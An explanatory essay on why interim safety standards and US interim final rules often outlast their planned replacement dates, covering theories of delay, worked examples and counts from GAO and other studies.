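# Interim safety standards that stay in force past their planned replacement date

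## What an interim safety standard is and how it can outlast its date

An interim safety standard is a requirement that a regulator, legislature or company adopts for a limited time and that is less demanding than the final standard due to replace it. Interim standards appear in food law, product safety and transport, and more recently in government and company rules for artificial intelligence. Some are replaced on schedule, but others last for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed brominated vegetable oil in soft drinks on an interim basis in 1970, pending further safety studies, and did not withdraw the permission until 2024.

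An interim standard can be less demanding than its successor in three ways. It can set a looser limit, allowing more of a chemical or a hotter surface. It can require less proof, such as a manufacturer's own test where the final standard will require an independent one. Or it can leave out some products, users or hazards. One standard can do all three, but each affects risk differently. A looser limit usually leaves some extra risk that engineers can estimate. Weaker proof leaves an unknown amount of extra risk, possibly none, because the product may already be as safe as the final standard would require without anyone having shown it. Narrower coverage leaves some of the danger unaddressed, however strict the standard is for what it covers.

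### The parts of an interim standard

The *Emergency Interim Consumer Product Safety Standard Act of 1978*, a short US statute on home insulation, contains nearly all the parts of an interim safety standard. In it, Congress declared an urgent need for mandatory federal standards on cellulose insulation because too much of the material on sale did not meet minimum safety standards and could burn or corrode. For the interim requirement, Congress adopted the flame and corrosion requirements in an existing specification of the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. It also ordered manufacturers to print a notice on every container that the standard was based only on laboratory tests, which do not represent actual conditions in a home.

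The Consumer Product Safety Commission was responsible for writing the final standard. The Act set no replacement date (the date by which the final standard should be in force). Instead, the Commission had to write a final standard if it determined that the interim one did not adequately protect the public. Under the Act's default, which applied if nobody acted, the interim standard would stay in force until a final standard took effect or the Commission revoked it.

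The remaining part is the power to extend a date. The Act set out this power in detail for amendments to the interim standard, but it set no deadline for replacing the standard. Whenever the purchasing agency revised its specification, the Commission had 45 days to publish the revision as a proposed amendment. It could take up to 150 more days to study the science or the economic consequences, then further extensions of 45 days each if it gave its reasons to the public and to two congressional committees. Acting together, the committees could forbid any of these 45-day extensions after the first. Once the proposal was published, there was a 30-day comment period. The Commission then had 90 days to adopt the amendment, unless it found that consumers did not need it or that it would burden industry unduly.

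### Three defaults

The default matters most when a replacement date exists and the regulator is late. In an invented example, home battery packs have started to catch fire, and a regulator adopts an interim standard on 1 January 2030. It requires the casing of packs above one kilowatt-hour to stay below 80 °C in a test that the maker runs itself. The final standard, due on 1 January 2033, will lower the limit to 60 °C, require testing by an independent laboratory and cover packs of every size. The work falls behind, and the final standard is not ready by that date.

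Under a continuation default, the 80 °C rule stays in force, so makers can legally keep selling the same packs in 2033, and in 2043 if nobody acts. If the text has no provision for a late replacement, the result is usually the same, because a rule stays in force until someone repeals it.

Under an expiry default, the interim standard or the permission it gives ends, and the effect depends on whether the standard allowed sales or restricted them. If the law otherwise bans such packs and the interim standard let them onto the market, sales stop on 1 January 2033, and the makers badly want the regulator to finish the replacement. If packs are otherwise free to sell and the interim standard was the only restriction, its expiry leaves no limit, and households are less protected than before. *Interim-Final Rules* (Asimow, 1999) describes a real expiry default in US tax law, adopted in 1988, under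 which temporary tax regulations lapse after three years unless the Treasury makes them final.

Under a stricter default, the law itself sets a tougher rule that takes effect if the regulator misses its deadline. In the battery case, it might be a 50 °C limit on all packs from 1 January 2033 until the regulator adopts something else. American lawyers call this a hammer provision. Sylvester (2024) classes it as a self-executing type of deadline, meaning the consequence takes effect without a lawsuit or a new vote. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, groups hammer provisions with court orders as negative incentives for slow agencies.

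### How US agencies make rules

Much of the evidence about interim standards comes from US federal agencies, which work under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency normally begins by publishing a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and inviting public comments. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives 30 to 60 days as the general comment period, and 180 days or more for some complex rules. The agency must base its conclusions on the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on how many comments favor each side, and it may change the proposal or drop it. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final rule, explains the rule's basis and purpose, and responds to the major criticisms. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later, or 60 days for a "major" rule, one with large economic effects.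 For the most economically significant rules, the agency must also assess costs, benefits and feasible alternatives, and a White House office reviews the draft.

This takes time that an agency may not have. The Act therefore lets agencies skip the proposal and the advance comments when they find "good cause" to think those steps "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (U.S. Code, 2014). *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) reports that agencies invoke the exception regularly.

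Agencies often use the exception to issue interim final rules. Such a rule usually binds people as soon as the agency publishes it. The agency then asks for comments and typically says it will answer the significant ones and issue a final rule with any changes they call for. Asimow collected examples from December 1997. In one, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered more frequent inspections of fuel pumps on the Boeing 747. In another, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended the upcoming start date of its regulations on ethylene oxide, an industrial gas, after it learned of explosions in equipment at facilities using the gas. An interim final rule has the same legal effect as any other final rule, and courts review it the same way.

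The name "interim final rule" causes confusion. Asimow recounts that one US court could not tell whether "interim-final" meant a finished text for a limited period or a provisional text that would apply indefinitely. He uses it for the provisional text. Such a rule is interim in its procedure, because the public has not yet commented on it, but it may be exactly as strict as whatever replaces it. It counts as an interim standard only where a more demanding requirement is due to follow. The record of these rules still helps show how often agencies finish provisional work. The Government Accountability Office, in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), found no later final rule for 55% of the major interim final rules it reviewed.

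Specialists disagree about whether an agency must issue a final rule to conclude an interim one. Asimow writes that the law ordinarily imposes no such duty. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, advises agencies in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) to issue a final rule that reaffirms, modifies or withdraws the interim one as fast as their resources and priorities allow. This advice is not binding, but a research report to the Conference treats publication in final form as obligatory even where the agency changes nothing. Asimow's reading seems safer because the Administrative Procedure Act never mentions interim final rules. In 1995 the Conference suggested that agencies consider committing themselves to a deadline for answering comments or to an end date for the rule. Asimow reviewed the interim final rules from the last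 quarter of 1997 and found no such commitment in any of them.

### Four ways of persisting

An interim standard can outlive its intended term by four routes.

1. Someone extends the replacement date repeatedly. Each extension may be lawful and have decent reasons behind it. Even an expiry default can give way to this: California's emergency regulations lapse after 120 days, yet Asimow's interviews indicated that the responsible state office frequently had to authorise their re-adoption for many further periods of 120 days.
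2. The replacement date passes without consequence. Nobody extends it, nobody issues the final standard, and the interim standard carries on.
3. There was never a date, only a condition, as in the insulation statute. The interim standard lasts for as long as the condition goes unmet, or for as long as nobody checks.
4. The regulator makes the interim text final without changing it. For interim final rules this is routine: the Office of the Federal Register describes a brief final rule that confirms the decision to make no changes.

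Only repeated extension and a date that passes without consequence are missed dates in the strict sense. An extension counts even if an authorised body moved the date and the new one has not been missed, because the final standard was not in force by the original date, which shows what the regulator first undertook to do. When replacement depends on a condition, there is no date to miss. One can complain that the Commission never decided whether the interim insulation standard was good enough, but not that it missed a deadline. A regulator that confirms its interim text may do so on time, and the date alone doesn't show whether it abandoned the fuller protection it once planned or learned that nobody needed it.

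The phrase "without consequence" also needs qualifying, because some dates are more binding than others. *Agency Delay* (Hickey, 2018) describes Congress's options. If a statute is silent on timing, an agency must still act "within a reasonable time". Congress can add a nonbinding time frame or a hard deadline, and where timing matters most it can attach a statutory penalty to lateness. According to a congressional research briefing republished by KFF (2013), a health-policy organisation, courts generally compel an agency to act promptly once it has missed a statutory deadline. Somebody has to sue for that to happen. A date in an agency's own plan, or in a company's policy, may not be enforceable in court at all.

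### When persistence does harm

An interim standard may last a long time because it turned out to be adequate. Asimow found that many of the interim final rules still awaiting a final version after three years were aviation directives that never attract comment, and he thought the Federal Aviation Administration was justified in leaving them as they were. An interim standard can even be better than its planned successor if the successor would cost a great deal and prevent very little harm.

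Showing that a delay caused harm requires evidence that the final standard would have prevented injuries at an acceptable cost. Suppose that makers in the battery example sell two million packs a year, and that fires would fall from ten per million packs under the interim standard to four under the final one. Each year of delay then allows 12 extra fires. If the final standard adds $5 to the cost of a pack, it costs $10 million a year, or about $830,000 per fire prevented. If one fire in four seriously injures someone, that is about $3.3 million per serious injury avoided, which many regulators would pay. If the standard adds $100 per pack instead, the cost for the same length of delay is about $67 million per serious injury avoided, which most would probably not pay.

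Real cases rarely come with such numbers. Asimow points out that an agency that uses the good-cause exception avoids some of the analysis that other statutes require. Many agencies publish estimates anyway. The Government Accountability Office found information on economic effects in 38 of the 41 major interim final rules issued between January 2013 and the start of the Covid-19 emergency. But those estimates concern the interim rule, while the harm from persistence depends on the difference between the interim standard and the final one. Until someone writes the final standard, its costs and benefits are largely guesswork.

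## Theories of why temporary rules stay in force

The main theories of why temporary rules last come from outside safety regulation. Political scientists developed them to explain how welfare programs survive or decay, a legal scholar to explain statutes with end dates, and economists to explain why people put off unpleasant tasks. This work suggests five explanations for why interim safety standards last. The standard may stay in force by default unless someone acts. Replacing it may require more resources than the agency can spare. Firms that have invested in it may defend it. It may be that nobody is required to produce the evidence a final standard needs, or that the interim standard turned out to be adequate. Because several of these can be true of the same rule, and at least one can easily be fitted to any overdue rule after the fact, each should be tested against a prediction that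 could turn out to be wrong.

### The default favors inaction

In *Temporary Legislation*, a study of US statutes with built-in end dates, Gersen (2007) argues that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that a temporary law lapses if nobody acts, while a permanent one continues. This default matters because a bill has to pass several procedural hurdles, and opponents can stop it at each of them. Blocking a change is almost always easier than making one, so whoever prefers the default outcome starts with an advantage.

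By this reasoning, an interim standard with a continuation default is already a permanent rule. Its supporters can keep it by doing nothing, while those who want the final standard have to get it adopted. The US Constitution uses the opposite arrangement for the army, which Congress may fund for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the *Federalist Papers* by arguing that it would force Congress to debate the need for an army at least every two years and would alert the public each time. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously correct. Legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully because they know it will end, and may also renew it with less care.

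If interim standards last because they continue by default, agencies should replace them sooner when the default is expiry or a stricter rule than when it is continuation, as with the 1978 insulation standard. Finding no such difference between otherwise similar rules would be strong evidence against this explanation. Even a clear difference would not quite prove it, because legislatures probably attach the tougher defaults to subjects they already care about.

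The record of expiring statutes gives this explanation partial support. The US Congress let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it let its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent. Yet it extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no influence on hiring. Japan extended or re-enacted temporary laws on its textile industry for twenty years. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm. When a rule expires by default, somebody has to decide whether to keep it, and they may well extend it again.

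Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, models renewal votes and argues that they depend on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one lapsed, rather than on the temporary policy itself. The same is likely to hold for interim standards. Making them expire by default should speed up replacement mainly where the lapse would hurt someone with the means to complain, such as manufacturers shut out of a market, rather than consumers who may not know they are losing a protection.

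### Replacement costs more than the agency can spare

Gersen divides the cost of a law into enactment costs, which legislators bear when they pass it, and maintenance costs, which supporters bear in other years when they defend it against repeal or amendment. A temporary law usually takes less effort to enact at first, but it must be enacted again at its end date to stay in force. Suppose a permanent law would take 10 units of political effort, while a temporary one would take 6 now and 8 to renew in three years. Counting only enactment costs, the temporary law is easier overall only if legislators discount effort three years away by more than half, which means valuing each year's effort at less than about 79% of the previous year's. That is a steep discount, so Gersen thinks short-term laws probably have higher total enactment costs, though he argues that savings on maintenance may offset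 this.

For an interim safety standard, the second round is writing the final standard. Under a continuation default, nobody ever has to do it. The agency uses its 6 units and can postpone the other 8 indefinitely. Those 8 units cover testing, economic analysis, answers to public comments and perhaps a lawsuit, and this work needs the same staff as any hazard that has appeared since. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration is an obvious place to look for this problem because it is known for slow rulemaking.

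If agencies leave interim standards in force because they lack resources, extra money and staff should bring replacements forward. So should anything that makes the final standard easier to write, such as an existing technical specification that the agency can copy. If agencies with growing budgets left interim standards in place for as long as agencies with shrinking ones, lack of resources would not be the reason. One weakness of this explanation is that an agency with the staff to write ten other rules could have written the replacement instead of one of them. It chose to give the replacement lower priority, whether or not that choice was sensible.

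### A model of repeated delay

High costs can explain why an agency never finishes a rule, but not why it might sincerely plan to finish next year and then make the same plan a year later. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models this pattern. In the model, a person who gives extra weight to the present faces a task with a one-off cost now and a stream of benefits that starts in the next period.

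Let C be the cost of writing the final standard and b the yearly benefit once it exists, starting the year after the work. Officials count everything that happens this year in full and multiply everything later by β, a number between 0 and 1. (The full model also includes ordinary discounting, which makes each later year count slightly less than the one before. Leaving it out keeps the arithmetic short.) Acting now costs C. Acting next year costs only βC as the officials see it today, so waiting saves them (1 − β)C. Waiting also loses one year of benefits, which they count as βb. They therefore delay when

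(1 − β)C > βb.

With C = 10, b = 2 and β = 0.8, delay saves 2 and loses 1.6, so they wait. The numbers are the same the next year, so they wait again. After ten years they have given up benefits of 20 to put off a cost of 10 that they still face.

If a penalty of 1 falls in the year after a missed date, the loss from waiting rises to 0.8 × (2 + 1) = 2.4. This exceeds the gain of 2, so the officials act at once. Any penalty above 0.5 would work, even though the task costs 10, because the total loss from waiting only has to exceed the gain from waiting one more year. But a legislature that misjudges the agency's costs can easily set the penalty too low. If the real cost were 15, delay would save 3 and the penalty of 1 would fail. Some delay is also reasonable when costs are temporarily high. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) found in *Incentives for procrastinators* that when the person setting the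 incentives cannot observe the costs, the best available scheme typically punishes delay more as time passes.

Endless delay in the model also requires a mistake about the future. With these numbers, officials will tolerate a wait of one year but not two, because two years of lost benefits count as 3.2 against a saving of 2. If they correctly foresaw a long delay, they would act now, but each year they expect the work to happen the next year. A small error is enough to cause this, such as believing that β will be 0.84 next year when it is always 0.8. At 0.84, waiting would save 1.6 and lose 1.68, so they expect to act next year and are willing to wait until then. When next year comes, β is still 0.8, and they wait again.

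In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, β, the extra discount people apply to everything after the present, can represent a short time in office as well as weak will. They took the formula from Phelps and Pollak's 1968 work on how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of later ones. Successive officials resemble those generations because the present official bears the whole burden of a difficult rulemaking, while much of the benefit arrives under a successor.

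An interim rule can also stay in force indefinitely when officials make no forecasting mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an official cares only about results during her own tenure and has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year. The benefits she can expect to see from finishing the permanent rule total 8 (1.6 next year, 1.28 the year after, and so on), which is less than the cost of 10. She therefore never finishes it, and neither does any successor in the same position. A penalty of 1 for every late year would raise her expected gain from finishing the rule to 12, so she would finish it.

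In the model, adding a better option can also keep officials from carrying out a good one. Suppose a modest upgrade to the interim standard costs 3 and yields 1 a year. Delay would save 0.6 and lose 0.8, so officials with only this option would make the upgrade immediately. If they can instead choose the full final standard, which costs 10 and yields 2 a year, they will prefer it over any horizon longer than about nine years. They plan to write it, put it off every year, and end up with neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person can complete only one task, and only once. An agency that can make the modest upgrade first and write the full standard later might avoid this problem.

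If the model describes agencies, ambitious final standards should be late more often than modest ones, and delays should depend more on the cost of the next year's work than on how many injuries the standard would eventually prevent. Small but certain penalties should also noticeably reduce delays. If they don't, either the model is wrong about agencies or the costs are much larger, relative to the benefits, than in this example.

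### What laboratory experiments add

Experiments on individuals give some support to the idea that people favor whatever is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave participants a series of imaginary decisions, such as how to invest a large inheritance. One group saw a neutral list of options, while another learned that much of the money was already in one of them. Across the experiments, people stuck disproportionately with the existing choice. University staff showed the same tendency in their real choices of health and retirement plans.

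This finding has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decisions with samples of 311 and 316 Americans, after registering their plans. They found strong support for the bias in the decisions on budgets, investments and college jobs, but not in the fourth.

The best-known experiment on deadlines did not replicate. In a 2002 paper, Ariely and Wertenbroch compared people given a separate deadline for each of several tasks, people who set their own deadlines, and people with a single deadline on the last day. They reported that the first group did best, which would support having legislatures set deadlines for agencies. In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2026) repeated the study with adults enrolled at a large US public university and found that the deadlines had a negligible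 effect on all three measures of performance.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) then published *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* on the blog Data Colada, presenting what they describe as evidence of fraud in the original data. The journal has retracted the paper, according to *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (Ynetnews). In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory. Wertenbroch welcomed the replication and pointed to other researchers' studies of commitment devices. The 2002 result should not be used as evidence in an argument about regulatory deadlines.

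Even the better-supported finding on the status quo transfers poorly to institutions. A participant with an imaginary inheritance can switch investments at no cost, so sticking with one reveals a preference. An agency faces switching costs, and it might keep an interim standard for decades even if nobody there had any bias toward it. It also decides through staff analysis, outside comments and legal review, which may cancel or strengthen individual biases. The officials who chose the interim standard may also have left before its replacement date. The experiments make it plausible that regulators favor the existing text, but they don't show how much of a ten-year delay comes from that preference.

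### Firms defend what they have invested in

Once a standard is in force, people make decisions based on it. In the invented example, manufacturers of battery packs design casings for 80 °C, buy their own test equipment and sign supply contracts on those terms. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term path dependence for such processes, in which each step along a path raises the relative benefit of continuing on it. The starting choice may have been provisional or even arbitrary, but the decisions people have since based on it keep it in place.

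Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such processes because it depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, people can use their authority to increase their own power, and it is complex and opaque. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) relates these four reasons to the US Congress. For interim standards, collective action and complexity probably matter most. In the battery example, the cheaper version of the final standard costs $10 million a year. If five firms make the packs and cannot pass the cost on, a year's delay saves each of them $2 million, enough to pay for lawyers and lobbyists. The delay also allows 12 fires, but the households affected don't know in advance that they will be, and few of them could follow the argument over the standard, which will be about casing temperatures and test methods.

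Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, describes how firms adapted to a legal provision and then protected it. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits, mainly pensions, with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Until then, insurers had run most plans, pooling the medical risks of many firms. Corporations rushed to finance their own plans to escape state rules. After that, they only had to prevent any revision of the clause, which they managed fairly easily because of their lobbying strength, the complexity of the issue and the difficulty of passing any law.

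Hacker uses the case to illustrate policy drift, meaning a change in what a policy does without much change in its text. The interim battery standard, which covers only packs above one kilowatt-hour, could drift in a similar way. If nearly all packs sold in 2030 are that large, the standard covers nearly the whole market. If buyers then move to smaller packs and two-thirds of sales fall below the threshold by 2040, it covers only a third of the market, even though its text hasn't changed. Drift can be accidental, but Hacker argues that much of it is political, because people who benefit from the growing gap try to block efforts to close it. He expects drift where insiders cannot easily turn a policy to new purposes and where the political system makes formal change hard.

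Investment does not always favor the interim standard. A firm that has already built packs to the 60 °C limit would like the law to require that limit, because this would burden its rivals. Drift can also create opposition. Galvin and Hacker examined drift in labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and argue that it produces new incentives, interests and alliances, which sometimes lead to large reforms.

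If compliance spending keeps interim standards in force, they should last longest where a few firms have spent heavily on complying and would have to spend again under a replacement. Those firms should be among the opponents of replacement, and standards without such defenders should not last as long. There is already some evidence against this, since many of the overdue interim final rules that Asimow studied were aviation directives on which nobody ever comments. Industry resistance seems unlikely to explain those delays. It is harder to rule out elsewhere, because a firm that keeps a proposal off an agency's agenda leaves little trace.

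### Nobody has to produce the evidence

Regulators often adopt an interim standard because they don't yet know enough to write the final one. Gersen makes the best case for doing so. When a first decision has a good chance of being wrong, a law that comes up for reconsideration lets legislators use what they have learned in the meantime. Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance of choosing the right limit today and a 90% chance after three years of accident records. Reviewing the rule then would cut the chance that the limit is wrong from 40% to 10%, while without a review it would stay at 40%.

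Gersen sees two further advantages in temporary laws. People tend to overestimate new and vivid dangers, and a temporary law lets legislators respond to a frightening event while putting off long-term commitments until the alarm has faded. A temporary law can also get firms to share information. Firms often know more than legislators about their own products and have reason to hide damaging information. If they must come back for a renewal, legislators can punish them for misleading anyone the last time. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop funding at each one, which gives the entrepreneur a reason to report honestly.

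All of these gains depend on someone having to revisit the standard. If the interim standard continues by default, a battery maker whose private tests show casings starting fires at 78 °C gains nothing by sending the results to the regulator. If the standard expires by default and the maker would lose its right to sell, it has to persuade the regulator that its packs are safe, and staying silent becomes risky. When an interim standard is weaker than its planned successor, public alarm can also fade before the final standard is due, so the pressure that might have got it adopted may be gone.

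Gersen concedes that better information may go unused, as it did with the hiring credit. He adds that firms may treat a temporary rule differently from a permanent one, which makes the temporary rule a poor test of the permanent one. A battery maker might not redesign its packs for a limit that could change in three years, so the regulator would learn little about what a permanent limit would cost. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, goes further and argues that laws with end dates lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. In part, she disputes that repeated renewals make Congress face the full cost of a program. This budget argument applies less to safety rules, where the missing information is usually technical.

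If missing evidence keeps interim standards in force, how long they last should depend on who had to supply the data. The regulator should replace or confirm an interim standard sooner when the law names a party to supply the data, sets a date and takes away a permission if the data don't arrive. A permission that runs "pending further study" should last longer if no one in particular has to do the study. If the studies arrived on time and the interim standard still stayed in force for decades, missing evidence does not explain the delay.

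### The interim standard was adequate

O'Donoghue and Rabin open their paper with Voltaire's remark that the better is the enemy of the good. They read it as a warning that people who hold out for a better task may never finish a good one. In a footnote, they admit that Voltaire meant something closer to leaving alone what isn't broken. An agency that never replaces its interim standard could be holding out for a better replacement instead of finishing a good one, or it could be leaving alone a standard that works.

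Their model separates the two cases by defining procrastination as the failure to do something worth doing. If the final standard in the earlier example still cost 10 but yielded only 0.5 a year, all its future benefits together would be worth 9.5 with ordinary discounting of about 5% a year. Even officials who gave the future its full weight would be right to leave the interim standard alone. Gersen makes a similar point about legislation. When the first decision was probably correct, a second round of lawmaking imposes costs just to keep it and gives its opponents a chance to kill it.

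If an interim standard stays in force because it is adequate, injuries under it should be rare and stay rare as sales grow and products change. Countries with a stricter standard should not have noticeably lower injury rates. When the agency eventually issues the final standard, the new rule should change little or prevent few injuries. A sharp fall in injuries after a cheap replacement would show that the interim standard had been inadequate, at least in its last years.

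These checks need injury data, which may be missing for the same reason that the final standard is late. Their results can also change unnoticed if a replacement that was once prohibitively expensive becomes cheap. An agency that has done these checks and is satisfied can say so by confirming the interim text. If it says nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was satisfied or never checked.

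## Counts of how many interim rules are replaced

Nobody appears to have counted how many interim safety standards are replaced by a final standard on time. The closest evidence comes from studies of US interim final rules, which agencies put into force before taking public comments, and from studies of the deadlines Congress sets for rules in general. Interim final rules usually have no replacement date, so counts of them show what agencies do when they face no consequences for not finishing.

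Asimow read the Federal Register for one quarter in each of 1989, 1991 and 1994, listed the interim final rules and checked whether agencies had made them final within three years. He left out rules that soon expired by their own terms, such as one closing a river for a fireworks show. He also counted about 150 rules from late 1997, but those were too recent to follow up.

For *Interim Final Rules: Not So Interim* (2020), the American Action Forum searched the database of the White House office that reviews significant rules. It found 1,493 completed reviews of interim final rules since November 1993, removed the rules that agencies had withdrawn or never published, and looked for a later rule under each remaining rule's identifier. The Forum, an advocacy think tank, used the result to argue that Congress should consider an expiry date for all interim final rules.

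The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 116 major interim final rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Two analysts independently read the documents for each rule, and a third settled their disagreements. For a 2012 report, GAO followed up on 77 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal but had opened to comment.

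| Count | Rules followed | Checked | No replacement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimow, first quarter of 1989 | 92 | After three years | 42 (46%) |
| Asimow, third quarter of 1991 | 90 | After three years | 38 (42%) |
| Asimow, second quarter of 1994 | About 139 | After three years | 73 (53%) |
| GAO, major rules, 2003–2010 | 77 | June 2012 | 26 (34%), counting a published response to comments as follow-up |
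| American Action Forum, significant rules, 1993–2020 | 1,392 | Late 2020 | 852 (61%) |
| GAO, major rules, 2013–2025 | 116 | By August 2026 | 64 (55%) |

### What kinds of rules they were

Routine aviation rules inflate Asimow's figures. Of the 73 rules from 1994 that were still interim after three years, 50 were Federal Aviation Administration rules that ordered particular aircraft checks or reassigned airspace. Without those 50, 23 of about 89 rules, or 26%, were still interim. The true share for other agencies is somewhat higher if the sample included routine aviation rules that became final. It probably included few, since Asimow reports that the agency does not bother to finalise such rules.

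The American Action Forum and GAO avoid this problem by looking only at significant or major rules, but most major interim final rules concern money. GAO's list includes many rules on Medicare payments, farm conservation programs, veterans' copayments and business loans. Judging by their titles, only around a dozen of the 116 rules on the list create, delay or suspend a protection for health, safety or security. One covers underground storage of natural gas, and two are emergency workplace standards for Covid-19. Another postpones a protection by giving more time to comply with training requirements for new truck and bus drivers. The titles don't show whether a stricter rule was supposed to follow any of these rules.

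It is hard to know how interim safety standards would compare with other interim rules. Writing a stricter standard takes far more work than confirming an interim text, which suggests agencies would replace true interim standards less often. But an agency that plans no changes loses little by leaving a rule provisional, whereas one that has promised stronger protection may face pressure from injured people or campaigners to deliver it.

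### Rules that ended without a final version

A rule with no final version may no longer be in force. The American Action Forum describes its 852 rules as remaining in place, but it only checked for later rules under the same identifiers and found none. Some interim rules cover a fixed period and need no final version once it ends. GAO's list includes one rule on veterans' medication copayments in 2014, another for 2015, and a rule on scallop fishing in 2021 and 2022.

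Courts end some interim rules before agencies replace them. The American Action Forum reports that a federal judge ruled in December against two October 2020 rules on visas for skilled workers. The judge found their connection to the pandemic too weak to justify skipping the usual procedure. Both rules are also in GAO's sample. If neither has a final version, that is little evidence that officials let a temporary rule become permanent.

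Asimow's figures suffer less from this problem, because he excluded short-lived rules and counted dropped rules separately (one from 1989 and two from 1991).

Lack of time does not fully explain why many interim rules have not been replaced. The Forum found that 88% of the Trump administration's interim rules had no replacement by late 2020, though it acknowledges that their short history may inflate that figure. The share was 69% for the Obama administration, 49% for the George W. Bush administration, and 61% for the Clinton administration, whose rules were by then at least 19 years old.

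The result is similar for GAO's sample of 116 rules. Only ten were less than three years old when GAO began its audit in March 2025. Even if none of those ten had a final version, at least 54 of the other 106 rules (51%) still lacked one.

The Forum found that older rules had not generally been replaced more often than newer ones. If rules from different periods are otherwise comparable, this suggests that agencies usually replace an interim rule within its first few years or not at all. That would fit O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of repeated delay. The comparison is rough, though, because replacement rates differ widely between administrations and do not follow the age of the rules.

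The Forum draws a stronger conclusion, that agencies use interim rules to get around the normal comment process. Its data are compatible with that, but also with inertia, because you can't tell from a count of unreplaced rules whether an agency never meant to finish or forgot. Asimow describes busy staff who feel no pressure to deal with the comments once a rule is in effect. Some agencies counter this with computer tracking and periodic reminders from the general counsel's office.

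### Replacements under a different number

The Forum's search depends on the Regulation Identifier Number, a code attached to each rulemaking. This sometimes works well. In September 2021, for example, the Small Business Administration's *Borrower Appeals of Final SBA Loan Review Decisions* (2021) made parts of a 2020 interim rule final under the same number, so a search by number would find it even though the title changed.

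Three rules on the Veterans Choice Program, which paid for veterans' care outside government hospitals, show how the method can fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs issued one interim rule in November 2014 and a second, on driving distances, under the same number in April 2015. In December 2015 it issued a third with the same title as the first but a new number. A search by number could count the driving-distance rule as a replacement for the whole first rule, and it would miss the third rule.

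The errors therefore run in both directions. The Forum also counts a rule as replaced if another interim rule took its place, so some of the 39% it treats as replaced are still provisional.

The 61% looks too high as an estimate of how many rules agencies never followed up. GAO checked individual rules from 2003 to 2010 and found no follow-up for 34%, even though the newest had existed for only about a year and a half. The Forum's rates for the two administrations in office during those years are 49% and 69%. Part of the gap arises because the two counts cover different sets of rules and GAO accepted a response to comments as follow-up. Still, a lower rate fits Asimow's judgment that agencies usually finish emergency rules that have a significant effect outside government.

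Lack of public interest may explain the unfinished aviation directives, but it doesn't explain the unfinished major rules. One of the 26 rules in GAO's earlier report, which defined a pre-existing medical condition for the purposes of the Affordable Care Act, drew 4,627 comments, and the agency had published no response to them. In the newer sample, 109 of the 116 rules received at least one comment, so at least 57 of the 64 rules without a final version did too. One comment may not amount to much, and GAO found that the number per rule ranged from one to more than 120,000.

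### The effect of the pandemic loan rules

GAO's 55% figure depends heavily on one unusual program. Thirty of GAO's 116 rules came from the Small Business Administration and implemented the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses to cover payroll during the pandemic. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center found that interim final rules made up 36% of the economically significant final rules reviewed in 2020, compared with 17.1% from 1994 to August 2021. It attributes much of the increase to these loan rules.

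GAO does not report which of its 116 rules later became final. Excluding the Small Business Administration's 30 loan rules, the share without a final version is therefore somewhere between 40% and 74%. If the agency finalised none of its loan rules, they account for 30 of the 64 rules without a final version, which leaves 34 of the other 86, or 40%. If it finalised all 30, all 64 are among the other 86, or 74%.

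The 2021 final rule on loan appeals narrows this range slightly. If GAO counted it, at least one loan rule became final, and the lower bound rises to 35 of 86, or 41%. The Treasury issued one more rule on the same program, but moving it into the loan group would change either bound by only about a percentage point.

The true figure is probably much nearer to 41% than to 74%. Every further loan rule that became final would raise the rate for the other rules by just over one percentage point, so the agency would have had to finalise ten of them before the rate passed 50%. It had little reason to do so, because many of the 30 rules were quick revisions of earlier ones, with titles such as "Revisions to First Interim Final Rule", and the program was meant to last only as long as the emergency. Appeals were an exception, because borrowers could still dispute decisions after the lending stopped.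 Checking the other 29 rules individually would settle the question.

Excluding aviation directives and loan rules, the checks of individual rules suggest that agencies leave roughly a quarter to two-fifths of interim final rules without a final version. This range is lower than the headline figures, and it depends on the guess about the loan rules being right. None of the studies measured whether the lack of a final version left anyone worse off.

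### Deadlines set by Congress

A statutory deadline resembles a replacement date more closely, because it names a day by which the agency must act. R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) summarises a think-tank study in which Scott Atherley analysed data from the Office of Management and Budget. He found that agencies met fewer than half of their congressional rulemaking deadlines and missed more than 1,400 between 1995 and 2014, or about 70 a year. He names unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences as two of the main reasons agencies miss deadlines.

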